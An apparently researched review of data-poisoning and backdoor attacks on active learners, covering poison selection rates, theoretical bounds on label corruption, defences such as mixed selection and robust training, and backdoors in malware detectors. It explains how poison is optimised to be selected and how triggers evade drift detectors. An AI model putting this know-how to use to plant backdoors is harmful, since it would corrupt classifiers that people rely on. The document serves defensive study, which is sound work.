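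"Black-box" means different things in the two cases. The attacker in Double-Cross can't inspect the victim model but can query it with hundreds of thousands of images. In the transfer test by Zhi and colleagues, the attacker works only with a substitute model and never queries the victim. The results are therefore compatible, because an attacker who can make enough queries doesn't need the victim's parameters. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained a new generator for each network they attacked, so they didn't test transfer.

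Assuming the wrong acquisition function can hurt an attack almost as much as having the wrong model. ALA optimises its poison for entropy, and the poison did just as well under least confidence but much worse under margin. With the wave trigger and 0.5% poison on Fashion-MNIST, optimisation raised the selection rate from 21% to 86% when the learner used entropy, but only from 8% to 12% when it used margin, compared with 9% for random selection. Entropy and margin can disagree, as they did over the cat, dog and horse photographs.

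Margin is still not a safe choice, because the learner in Double-Cross used it and the attacker optimised for it. But an attacker who optimises for one selection score may gain little if the developer uses another. The black-box attacker in Double-Cross avoids this problem by aiming for misclassified images rather than a particular score. That might not work in Zhi and colleagues' pool, where the model also misclassifies every clean image.

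An attack may still work if selection falls back to random, because a strong trigger may need only the few poison images that random selection lets through. On SVHN, the wave trigger succeeded between 75% and 84% of the time under random selection with 1% poison. Zhi and colleagues don't say which datasets they used for the transfer test, but if the same pattern holds on SVHN, an attacker who knows nothing about the model's uncertainty could still implant a backdoor that usually works.

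## What can be proved about error and label counts

Unlike an experiment with one attack on one learner, a theorem can cover every attack within a given limit. Theorems on active learning usually bound both the final model's error and the number of labels requested. These correspond to the attacker's two objectives, so the theorems show how much of each an attacker could achieve with the same amount of corruption.

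### Label complexity and the disagreement region

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines label complexity as the number of requests the learner makes to the annotator. Theorists usually state it as a function of ε, the error the developer is willing to accept. In the threshold example, a conventional learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while the number an active learner needs grows only with log(1/ε). Reducing the target error from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the conventional learner's label count by ten and adds three or four labels to the active learner's.

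Most of the theory concerns a learner that keeps track of every rule that could still be correct. It requests labels only in the disagreement region, where those rules give different answers, and doesn't rank samples by uncertainty.

The saving depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks. Suppose each remaining rule differs from the correct one on at most a share r of the data. The rules can differ from it in different places, so the disagreement region may be much larger than r. The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the largest ratio of the region's size to r. If the true threshold is 0.6 and the remaining candidates run from 0.59 to 0.61, each is wrong on at most 1% of the range, but together they disagree on 2% of it, so θ is 2. For flat boundaries through the centre of a ball of evenly spread data, θ can be as high as π√d, where d is the number of features, or about 9 for nine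 features and 31 for a hundred.

Real data seldom fit any rule perfectly. Let R be the error of the best rule available, and let ε now mean the extra error above R. The learner can no longer discard a rule after one mismatch, and it saves fewer labels. Until recently, general results guaranteed a saving only when θ was small. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the main term of the label count and showed that, when no rule is perfect, active learning can reduce this term for every set of rules. This result assumes no attack. Most of the bounds below, which allow for an attack, still contain θ.

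### When only the labels are corrupted

*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies an attacker who tampers with the labels in a stream of samples but not with the inputs. This is the reverse of the clean-label attacks, since the samples are clean and the annotator is unreliable.

The attacker decides before the stream begins how to distort the labels in each round. The corruption in a round is the largest change the attacker makes to any input's label probability, and C is the total over n rounds. Flipping the labels of one rare kind of input therefore adds a full unit to C in every round, even when no such input arrives. Someone who plants samples in a pool avoids this waste, so the attacker in these theorems is weaker in that respect.

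Chen and colleagues first bound the error of a conventional learner, which sees every label. If C is at most n/8 and there is enough data, its extra error is at most about ε + RC/n. The corruption term disappears if some rule is perfect (R = 0), because the attacker can't concentrate on the inputs that actually arrive, so the honest label remains the most common one for every kind of input.

The standard active algorithm, RobustCAL, requests labels in the disagreement region and periodically deletes rules that have made clearly more mistakes than the current best. Chen and colleagues show that the usual margin for deletion is too tight, using a counterexample with three kinds of input and two rules.

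| Kind of input | Share of data | Honest label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Positive half the time | Positive | Negative |
| 2 | 1% | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | 35% | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Rule A has an error of 32% and rule B 33%. The attacker slightly distorts the coin-flip labels, making them positive 46.9% of the time instead of 50%. Rule A now appears to have an error of 34% and rule B 31%. Once there are enough samples to establish this difference with confidence, the learner deletes A, the better rule. The attacker can then stop, because no later label will bring A back. A conventional learner would recover as clean labels accumulated. The attack permanently raises the error by only one percentage point, but it requires very little corruption.

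The remedy is a wider margin that grows with the share of inputs on which two rules disagree. With this margin, RobustCAL has the same accuracy guarantee as the conventional learner and needs about as many labels as it would without an attack, provided that at most one-eighth of the samples seen so far are corrupted each time the algorithm deletes rules.

An attacker can break that condition by corrupting labels early. Suppose the stream has a million samples and the attacker flips the first 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of the total. When the active learner first compares its rules, the correct one may look like the worst, and the learner may permanently discard it. The conventional learner still has 999,000 clean labels to correct the mistake. The active learner is easier to poison in this case because it uses early labels to decide which later ones to request.

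### Never discarding a rule

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, CALruption, never permanently deletes a rule. It works in stages, each four times as long as the one before, and at the end of each stage it estimates how much worse each rule is than the best. It then usually requests labels where rules that seem close to the best disagree, and only occasionally where the disagreement involves rules that seem worse. It gives these rarer labels more weight to compensate. A rule that looked bad because of early corruption can therefore recover, and the longer later stages gradually outweigh the early ones.

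Their main theorem makes no assumption about when the corruption happens. If θ is a constant and n is at least about 1/ε², the extra error is of order

ε + C/n,

and the number of labels is roughly

R²n + log n + C.

The first two terms of the label count are the labels the learner would need without an attack. Each unit of corruption therefore adds about one label, ignoring logarithmic factors, and adds 1/n to the error bound.

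Suppose n is 1,000,000, ε is 0.1% and the best rule has an error of 2%. Without corruption, the formula gives about 400 labels, while a conventional learner would need about 21,000 randomly chosen labels. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The "worst timing" figures use the general theorem, and the "spread out" figures use a better bound that applies when corruption stays below 1/32 of every stage.

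| Corruption, C | Labels, worst timing | Extra error, worst timing | Labels, spread out | Extra error, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.1% | 400 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.2% | 400 | 0.102% |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 1.1% | 600 | 0.12% |
| 30,000 | 30,400 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 0.16% |

The conventional learner's error bounds match the last column, regardless of when the corruption occurs. If the corruption is spread out, the active learner reaches the same accuracy with a small fraction of the labels. With 3% corruption and the worst timing, the active learner's guarantees are worse than the conventional learner's for both error and number of labels.

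These are upper limits, though, and nobody has shown that an attacker can push CALruption that far. Chen and colleagues think the general bound is loose in many cases and leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap. The constants are also very large. The proof multiplies the C/n term by 24, and with 1,000 candidate rules it would require more than ten trillion unlabelled samples to reach the ε in this example. The formulas show how error and label counts grow, but they aren't useful for planning a real project.

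The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who adjusts the corruption after seeing which labels the learner requests. Chen and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### When inputs and labels are both corrupted

An older model, called malicious noise, gives the attacker more power. Each sample is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the attacker freely chooses both the input and the annotator's label, and can do so after seeing the learner's current state.

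*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) gave the first proof that active learning still saves labels under these conditions. Its learner can tolerate a poison share proportional to the target error ε, and the number of labels it needs grows exponentially more slowly with 1/ε than for any conventional learner. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen and Zhang, 2020) extended this to data with many features of which only a few matter. No algorithm, active or conventional, can tolerate a poison share above ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8% for a target error of 5%. Shen and Zhang's active learner comes within a constant factor of that limit.

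This is surprising because the learner in both papers selects samples in a narrow band around its current boundary, where an attacker would put poison. Suppose 1% of all samples are poison, and all of them lie in a band that contains 5% of the clean data. Poison then makes up about 17% of the band. If the band narrows to 1% of the clean data, that share rises to about 50%. The learner has to narrow the band to become more accurate, so it can't be expected to reach an error much below the overall share of poison.

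Shen and Zhang's learner copes with the concentrated poison by comparing the unlabelled inputs in the band with how clean data should be distributed, and giving suspicious ones less weight before it requests any labels. This relies on the fairly strong assumptions that the clean data come from a well-behaved family of distributions that includes the normal distribution, and that the true boundary is flat. Under those assumptions, an attacker needs roughly the same share of poison against the best active learner as against the best conventional one.

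### Learners that may refuse to predict

The attackers in the last two sections want to raise the overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* considers an attacker who wants one particular input misclassified and can replace any share η of the m samples, both inputs and labels. The paper's example is a developer who buys translations into a rare language from an existing collection and pays for each label. Someone with access to the collection could have altered both the sentences and their translations, so an honest annotator doesn't protect the developer.

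The learner in that paper can decline to give a reliable answer. When it does give one, it also reports a level of corruption, and the answer is certain to be correct if the attacker has corrupted no more than that level and the true rule is among those the learner considers. Under these conditions, the attacker can still cause the learner to decline.

Some refusals are unavoidable. Suppose two rules differ on a share 2η of the training samples, and the attacker relabels half of them. Each rule now conflicts with the data on a share η, so either could be the true one, and no learner can safely answer where they disagree. For flat boundaries and evenly spread data with nine features, a learner with plenty of data refuses at most about 20% of inputs when 1% of the samples are poisoned. With a hundred features, that limit rises to about two-thirds.

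The active version of the learner goes through the samples in order. It keeps every rule that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels bought so far, and requests a label when those rules disagree. At the end, it answers only where all the remaining rules agree. The true rule can't be discarded, because it makes mistakes only on corrupted samples and there are at most ηm of those. The main active-learning theorem in the paper has two parts:

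- The learner gives reliable answers on every input for which any learner with this guarantee could, including one that buys all m labels.
- It requests about θηm + θd labels, apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of samples that the available rules can label in every possible way (1 for a threshold).

The learner's selectivity therefore doesn't help the attacker make it less reliable, but the attacker can increase the number of labels it needs. The ηm in the label count reflects the worst case mentioned earlier, in which an attacker who can predict the learner's requests makes the first ηm of them all go to corrupted samples. For a threshold and 100,000 samples, the detailed formula gives about 1,500 labels at 0.1% corruption, 9,300 at 1% and 46,000 at 10%, leaving out an unknown constant. Active learning saves a lot of labelling at 0.1% corruption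 but probably little at 10%.

A second theorem shows that unpredictable requests help. If the attacker must corrupt the pool before the learner makes its random choices, the number of labels no longer depends on the size of the pool. A pool of 100,000 with 1% corruption contains 1,000 bad samples, but a random 1,000 drawn from it contains only about ten. However, the guarantee on reliability is weaker. In the example with nine features, the learner might refuse to answer on half of the inputs instead of a fifth.

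*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) covers conventional learners that must always answer. It reports that their lowest achievable error on a targeted input is of order dη when some rule fits the clean data, and proves that it is about √(dη) above the best rule's error when no rule does. With d = 10 and 0.1% corruption, that is an error of roughly 1% in the first case and roughly 10 percentage points above the best rule's error in the second. When no rule fits, the learner must also make random choices, because an attacker can force a deterministic learner to get the target wrong almost every time.

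### When the annotator is honest

In all the results so far, the attacker can falsify labels, which Müller and Böttinger's attacker can't do. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) comes closer to Müller and Böttinger's set-up, although its learners are conventional. The attacker sees n clean samples and can add any number of others, but every label must be correct and some rule in the set must fit all the samples.

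A learner that picks any rule consistent with all the labels has an expected error of at most order d log(n/d)/n, where n is the number of clean samples. This holds however many samples the attacker adds, because the rule must still fit all the clean ones. With 10,000 clean samples and d = 10, the bound is about 0.7%, ignoring constant factors.

More sophisticated learners can do worse. An attacker who plants as many samples as there are clean ones can push the error of one algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data, to 25%, even though every label is correct. The algorithm's guarantee relies on the samples being interchangeable, which is no longer true once some are planted. Learners that take a majority vote over large subsets lose at most a logarithmic factor, though a few planted samples can cause that loss.

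The argument for the simple learner also applies to an active learner that goes through the whole pool and requests a sample's label whenever the remaining rules disagree on it. By the end, the learner has every sample's label, either because it requested the label or because all the remaining rules agreed on it. Its final rule therefore fits all the clean data, and the same error bound applies.

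Under these conditions, the attacker can still raise the labelling cost but not the learner's error. A planted sample uses at most one label, and an honest label can only remove wrong rules, so it never makes the learner request a label for a clean sample it would otherwise have skipped. The attack therefore adds at most one label per planted sample.

That guarantee may not hold under a fixed labelling budget. It also requires that some rule fit every label, and the collision attack was designed to prevent that.

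### Finding fake accounts in a network

*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an honest annotator, but its learner tries to find fake vertices that an attacker has added to a graph, such as a social network. Each label shows whether a vertex is fake, so choosing a poison sample is useful to the learner. The learner does not train a classifier for later use.

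The attacker corrupts the input, which is the structure of the graph, but not the labels. They can create as many fake accounts as there are genuine ones and link the fakes to each other freely, but at most b genuine accounts can have any link to a fake one. The limit is on these accounts because fake profiles are easy to create, while persuading real users to accept them as friends takes effort.

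If the fakes make up a sizeable part of the graph, the algorithm can find them with a relative error of ε using about b/ε labels, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of genuine accounts linked to fakes increases the number of labels needed, but doubling the number of fakes doesn't necessarily increase it. General-purpose bounds for active learning would be useless here, because so many different groups of vertices could be the fakes that the bounds don't rule out having to label nearly every vertex.

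The theorem holds only if the genuine network is so well connected that no large group of real users looks like a cluster of fakes. If the developer accepts mistakes on 10% of all vertices, every large group of genuine users must have at least about a million times b neighbours outside the group, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Even with b = 1, the network would need more than a million people.

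### The same labels, used in two ways

None of these theorems gives an active learner better protection against error than the best conventional learner has. When the labels are fixed in advance, the reason is that a developer who has bought them all can run the active algorithm, reveal each label only when the algorithm requests it, and get exactly the model the active learner would have produced. Having all the labels therefore can't make a developer more vulnerable, provided the developer is free to ignore some of them.

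An active learner can be harder to poison than a conventional learner because of the choice of algorithm, for instance when the conventional one trusts every label it receives. It can also be harder to poison because of who controls the labels, when its annotator is honest and the conventional learner accepts labels from the attacker. Neither advantage supports Müller and Böttinger's argument that having two objectives makes the attacker's task harder. In Chen and colleagues' general bound, the error and the label count both increase with the same C.

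The theorems are much less informative about the neural networks in the experiments. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has to compare all the candidate rules, which isn't practical for a large network. A large network can also fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred samples, so the rules it could still learn would disagree about nearly everything else in the pool. The learner would then have to request almost every label and abstain from almost every prediction. Developers instead use scores such as entropy, which have none of these guarantees.

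## Defences that block selection or limit harm

Even without a proven guarantee, developers can make the learner less likely to select poison, or try to make any poison it selects harmless. Most of these defences require extra labels or reduce accuracy, and researchers have tested very few of them against poison designed for an active learner.

### Mixing selection methods

Miller and colleagues proposed making the selection rule unpredictable. Before each label, the learner selects by expected utility with probability p, and otherwise selects by uncertainty, picking the sample nearest the boundary. They also describe a version that replaces expected utility with random choice.

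| Selection method | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only (p = 0) | Two features: worse for about 15 labels, then recovers. Digits: the worst method | Digits: the best method |
| Mixed (p from 0.25 to 0.75) | Better as p rises, on both problems | Nearly the same accuracy for every p |
| Expected utility only (p = 1) | Fastest early fall in error, but settles on a worse boundary | Also settles on a worse boundary |
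| Random only | Holds up well | Two features: less accurate than the mixtures in the end. Digits: does poorly |

The published results are curves averaged over ten runs, without error rates, so the table can only rank the methods. With p = 0.75, the error on the digits fell quickly and steadily despite the attack.

The mixture works because the attacker adds the boundary sample with the lowest expected utility, while the expected-utility rule selects the sample with the highest. Poison is therefore selected almost only when the coin flip picks uncertainty sampling, so its expected share of the labels is about 1 − p, which falls from all of them at p = 0 to a quarter at p = 0.75. Some uncertainty sampling is still worth keeping because it offsets the class bias of expected utility and is good at finding unlabelled classes.

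Miller and colleagues say that mixing does not significantly reduce accuracy or speed. On the digits, though, pure uncertainty sampling was the best method without an attack, so mixing must have performed at least slightly worse. Their attacker also made the same kind of boundary sample whatever the learner did. An attacker who knew about the mixture might look for samples with misleadingly high expected utility, but nobody seems to have tried this.

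Random selection resists poisoning because it ignores the model, but this also makes learning slow. In the threshold example, once the search interval is 0.1 wide, nine out of ten random samples fall outside it and their labels add no information.

Mixing random choice with uncertainty-based choice avoids most of this waste. If a quarter of the choices use uncertainty, narrowing the interval to less than 0.001 takes about 40 labels on average, compared with ten for pure uncertainty and about 2,000 for pure random choice. In this example, if a share p of the choices is random, the learner needs on average at most 1/(1 − p) times as many labels as with pure uncertainty.

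### How much poison a random share keeps out

Suppose again that a pool of 10,000 samples contains some poison and the learner can request 500 labels. It picks a share p of those 500 samples at random and the rest by uncertainty. The table gives the expected number of poison samples labelled if the poison always ranks as more uncertain than the clean samples.

| Random share, p | 100 poison samples in the pool | 1,000 poison samples in the pool |
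|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 272 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 160 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 |

Making three-quarters of the choices random gives almost no protection against 100 poison samples, because the other 125 choices, which are based on uncertainty, are enough to take in all the poison. Random choices help only when there are more poison samples than uncertainty-based choices, as in the experiments of Miller and colleagues, where the attacker added a new sample every round and never ran out.

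Choosing part of each batch at random is more useful if the poison becomes less likely to be selected as the model retrains. Zhi and colleagues think this happened to their poison after the first retraining because the model's boundaries had moved. In their CIFAR-10 test with the wave trigger and 1% poison, the learner selected about 73 of the 100 poison images in its first batch of 100. If it had chosen half of every batch at random, the first batch would have had only 50 places for uncertain images. The learner would then have selected at most about 53 poison images over the whole run, provided that it picked no more of them for uncertainty later. With three-quarters of each batch chosen at random, the limit would have been about 30.

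### Combining acquisition functions

Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing randomly among several acquisition functions, or combining them, so that the attacker can't optimise for one fixed rule. They didn't test this, and nobody seems to have tested it since, but their selection rates indicate which combinations might work. The table shows the rates for the patch trigger with 0.5% poison, after the attacker had optimised the images for entropy.

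| Acquisition function | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 81.0% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| Least confidence | 88.8% | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| Margin | 31.3% | 13.4% | 31.0% |
| Random | 11.6% | 9.6% | 11.6% |

Combining entropy with least confidence would be almost useless, since both tend to select the same poison. Combining either with margin should keep more of it out. However, a learner that picked one function at random for each batch might use entropy in the first round, when most of this poison gets in. Splitting every batch between the functions would be safer.

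*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a broader mixture of selection methods, based on uncertainty, outlyingness, random choice and likely membership of a category of interest. This mixture also serves several of the developer's aims at once. The 2017 experiments mixed only two methods at a time, so they are not evidence for the four-way version.

Combining selection methods doesn't have to reduce accuracy on clean data. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) tests several methods that combine uncertainty and diversity. One of them reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training samples, seven percentage points more than core-set, a standard diversity method. The paper acknowledges that active learning may be vulnerable to poisoning but concentrates on accuracy.

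### Hiding the model that does the scoring

The transfer results of Zhi and colleagues suggest a defence that they don't discuss. Their poison didn't transfer even to a model with a different random starting point, so a developer could train a second model from a new starting point, keep it private and use it only to score the pool. This would require extra computation but no additional labels.

The private model would also be inaccessible to an attacker who can query only the public one, as in Double-Cross. It is unknown whether a private model would still select poison designed through such queries. A private model would not stop a trigger strong enough to work under random selection, as the wave trigger did on SVHN.

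*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) also relies on models that the attacker can't see, but it protects data that already have labels. After the attacker flips some of the labels, the developer trains several "proxy" models on the corrupted data and uses them to decide which examples to keep or how often to train on each. One of the paper's attacks tries to evade the defence, but the paper doesn't test an attacker who has the actual proxies or who optimises the flips against the way the developer trains them.

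### Retraining the feature extractor

Müller and Böttinger report that training the feature extractor along with the head "completely negates" the effect of their collision attack, although they give no figures. Training then pushes apart the features of colliding samples that have different labels. Because the poison samples are correctly labelled and look almost normal, they become useful training data.

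They still don't consider this a satisfactory defence. Retraining the extractor takes far more computation than training the head alone and brings back the risk of overfitting that freezing avoids. It also needs many labels, which the learner doesn't have at the start, and the attack takes effect before it has collected them. A developer who unfroze the extractor after 500 labels had been spent on poison might recover much of the lost accuracy. The attack would then have caused a delay but no lasting error.

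A pretrained extractor that already resists small changes to its inputs would avoid the shortage of labels, because whoever trained it supplied them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) tests this in conventional transfer learning, against an attack meant to make poison collide with one target image in feature space. With a robust base model, the collision didn't form, even when the later training on poisoned data was ordinary. Such an extractor should also make it harder to push photographs to the zero vector, since small changes to the pixels no longer move the features far. No one seems to have tried such an extractor in an active learner.

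### Robust training against Double-Cross

In adversarially robust training, the program looks for the small change to each training sample, within a set limit, that most increases the model's error. It then trains the model to give the correct answer despite that change. This discourages the model from relying on faint patterns such as a Double-Cross trigger.

Double-Cross tested robust training on CIFAR-10, using it in every round and adjusting the attack's settings to suit the defence. This is one of the few tests in which the attacker adapted. The backdoor succeeded 15.5% of the time with a fainter trigger and 23.2% with a stronger one, compared with an average of 68% in the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiments. The test with the stronger trigger was stopped after 20 rounds, and the paper suggests that further training might have raised its success rate by up to ten percentage points.

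That is a large reduction, but the backdoor still works. For comparison, a model that is right 90% of the time would put only about 1% of the images from other classes into any one wrong class, on average. The attacker can also strengthen the trigger until it exceeds the noise limit used in training. The triggers in this test were somewhat visible, but a person could still easily tell what each picture showed.

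Robust training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95% to 90% at the noise limit tested. Doubling the limit would have lowered it to 81%. The test didn't cover ImageNet because the robust models available for it lost at least 20 points of accuracy, a loss few developers would accept as protection against an attack that may never happen.

Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, limit how much each round of training can change the model. They add a penalty to the training loss,

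(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ is one of the model's parameters, θᵢ\* is its earlier value, and Fᵢ estimates how much that parameter matters for what the model has already learned. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner still selects by uncertainty, so the method only limits what a batch can do after labelling. Fajri and colleagues report better accuracy on attacked inputs than a recent rival method across six image datasets.

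They describe an attacker who alters the unlabelled pool, but in their experiments they alter samples that the learner has already selected and labelled. They then measure accuracy on altered test images. The results therefore provide little evidence about poison planted in the pool, which the learner must first select. The penalty might slow the learning of a backdoor, but it could equally slow the learning of anything new, including what the developer wants the model to learn.

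### A combined defence

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, combine several defences in one system:

- The learner groups the pool into clusters and, within each, selects the samples farthest from anything already labelled.
- The program makes altered copies of labelled samples, designed to fool the current model, and trains on those too. The copies keep the original labels, so they cost nothing to label.
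- The developer keeps a secret set of labelled samples and measures accuracy on it after each round. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, three new annotators relabel the latest batch.

The program discards any sample on which the new annotators disagree. If they agree with one another but not with the original annotator, it relies less on the original annotator in future.

They tested this defence on a small version of CIFAR-10 with 3,000 training images of aeroplanes and frogs. Without an attack, the defended system needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186. Uncertainty-based selection would have been a harder comparison.

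In the labelling attack, one annotator in eleven always labelled aeroplanes as frogs, and the others made mistakes 5% of the time. The learner that selected at random stayed between 44% and 52% accuracy, even with all 3,000 labels. The defended learner reached 89% with about a third of the labels. The random learner's low accuracy is difficult to explain, because an annotator who does one-eleventh of the work can mislabel only about 9% of the aeroplanes. Accuracy near 50% would be expected if nearly all the aeroplanes had the wrong label.

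The test against poison is less informative. Lin and colleagues made 67 poison images, each meant to help get one particular test image misclassified. The defended learner was about as accurate as the random one and needed half as many labels. But a targeted attack doesn't change overall accuracy, and they don't report how often the targeted images were still misclassified, so the result shows that the system stayed efficient, but not whether it resisted the attack.

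The secret check set has a similar limitation, because backdoors hardly affect accuracy on clean data. The collision attack might not set off the check either, because if it mainly uses up labels, accuracy stops rising but doesn't fall. Relabelling wouldn't help in either case, since the original labels were correct.

Even when an attack lowers accuracy, the check set must be fairly large to detect it. With 200 samples, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a batch that lowers accuracy by one point could easily pass. An active learner usually has few labels to spare for checking, but it has the advantage of receiving them in batches. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* points out that a developer who starts with clean data can test each new batch and reject it if accuracy falls, whereas someone who receives a poisoned dataset all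 at once would have too many possible subsets to test.

### What the annotator can catch

Miller and colleagues recommend putting samples that fit no known category well into an "unknown" class and leaving them out when training the model of any known class. They think this would have stopped the attack that filled spam with ordinary words, because those messages looked strange even for spam. Letting annotators reject samples should likewise stop many of the superimposed digits, but it does little against faint triggers, which rarely led the paid workers in the Double-Cross test to answer "unsure".

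Developers could train annotators to zoom in and look for tampering, but it is hard to tell them what to look for because the attacker can change the pattern at any time. Zooming in on every image would also make each label more expensive.

Asking several people to label the same sample protects against mistakes and dishonest workers. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) studies relabelling in active learning, using an annotator who gives the wrong label at a fixed overall rate. In a two-class problem where each person independently errs 5% of the time, three people will all give the same wrong label about once in 8,000 samples, but they will disagree on about 14% of samples. Under the rule used by Lin and colleagues, a batch sent for relabelling would lose about one clean sample in seven.

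Labelling everything three times would also reduce a budget of 500 labels to about 166 samples. Working out which annotators to trust uses fewer labels. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a method that estimates each worker's skill and honesty, and the difficulty of each task, from the pattern of the workers' answers. It works even without questions whose answers are known, and it performed well when workers were dishonest. These defences don't help when a malicious sample is labelled correctly.

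### Filtering out unusual samples

An alternative is to remove suspicious samples before the learner can select them. Pi, Lu and colleagues (2016) proposed an early defence for an active learner in *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification*, which Double-Cross groups with anomaly-detection methods. Double-Cross also explains that such filters are awkward for active learning because they remove samples unlike those the learner already handles well, which are the samples it looks for.

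Suppose a pool of 10,000 samples contains 100 poison samples, and a filter removes 90% of the poison and 5% of the clean samples. It then removes 90 poison samples and 495 clean ones. Losing those clean samples matters because the filter removes the most unusual ones, and the learner would have chosen many of them for its 500 labels. The loss is worst when the data are changing, because the first examples of a new class look like anomalies. Bressan and colleagues avoid this problem only because their learner's task is to find the fakes.

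A filter designed for conventional backdoors can rank poisoned samples as the most likely to be clean. *DLP* (2024) uses query methods from active learning to clean a labelled training set, and assumes that the most predictable samples are poisoned and the most difficult ones are clean. That assumption makes sense when a model quickly learns to associate an obvious trigger with its label. But the poison in an active learner's pool is designed to be difficult to predict, so the filter would mark it as clean.

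Attackers can also adapt to a filter that flags isolated points. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes an attack that packed its poison samples so closely together that none looked like an outlier, and still did significant damage. The reviewers caution that the attacker could see the test data, which probably exaggerated the damage. Each of the collision attack's 500 poison samples has 499 near neighbours, so none looks isolated either, even though the attack was not designed to evade a filter. A filter for groups of samples with almost identical features would probably find them. The learner would also lose little by using one, since there is seldom much reason to label near-duplicates.

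## The same two conditions in malware detection and language-model fine-tuning

Malware detection meets most of the conditions that the experiments so far have assumed. Attackers can add files to the pool, experts label only a few of them, and the model trains again on those labels.

Malware detectors go out of date because both malware and ordinary software keep changing, which is called concept drift. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

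Retraining requires labels for new files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, put the number of new malware samples at hundreds of thousands a day. To label one, an expert has to take the program apart or run it for a long time on an isolated machine. *CITADEL* (2025) calls sustained labelling impractical at the scale of Android malware. *Trident* (2026) calls active learning the main way to cope with drift.

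In one test, Chen, Ding and Wagner set a labelling budget of 200 apps a month, about one in twenty. Their selection method reduced the share of malware that the classifier missed from 14% to 9%. In one setting, it matched the accuracy of earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. The labels came from VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and no analysts took part.

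Attackers can use such services too. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that antivirus companies often train on feeds made up largely of user-submitted files. According to *Trident*, malware developers already often send early versions of their programs to public detection tools, so an attacker may need no special access to get a file into the pool.

Retraining can also help a detector recover from earlier poisoning. In *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) flipped some labels in an Android classifier's training data, then let it select new apps for labelling by uncertainty. On average, the classifier took nine months to come within 0.05 of the F1 score of one that had never been poisoned, and more poison delayed the recovery. The attacker stopped after the initial training, though,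 and so neither flipped later labels nor designed later apps to be selected.

### Poisoning the classifier and the drift detector together

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system with two models. A classifier decides whether a file is malware, and a drift detector looks for files unlike the training data. Analysts inspect only the k most drifted files and block any malware among them. The most drifted files also go into the next training set, so the drift score works as an acquisition function.

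The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs, which analysts correctly label as harmless, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector leaves it out of the top k samples chosen for inspection. The attacker therefore needs the drift detector to flag the harmless programs as unfamiliar, so that they enter the training set, but not to flag the malware later.

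When the learner selects samples by its own uncertainty, a working backdoor is enough to complete the last step. Here the attacker also has to get past a second model, which uses a different criterion for what is normal.

Yang and colleagues used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. They mostly set k to 500, which is about 8% of a month's Windows programs and 12% of a month's Android apps. The attacker knows a random tenth of the original training files and uses them to train substitute models, on which it designs the trigger. The trigger can only add to a program, since removing parts might break the program. On Windows, the attacker can safely change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

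The table shows how often malware with the trigger fooled the classifier, without taking the drift detector into account. The first figure in each pair is for an unpoisoned classifier, and the second is for one retrained with 1,000 poison samples (Windows) or 4,000 (Android).

| Data and size of trigger | Trigger designed on a substitute classifier | Trigger designed on a small substitute drift detector |
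|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 77.7%, 85.5% | 78.5%, 73.7% |
| Windows, large | 100%, 100% | 95.6%, 91.3% |
| Android, small | 72.1%, 87.8% | 72.2%, 87.3% |
| Android, large | 98.9%, 99.98% | 95.4%, 99.65% |

Most of the poisoned classifier's high error rate comes from the trigger alone. Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points for the small Android trigger. On Windows, it raised the rate by eight points in one case and lowered it by four or five in two others. The large triggers already succeeded so often without poisoning that it could add little.

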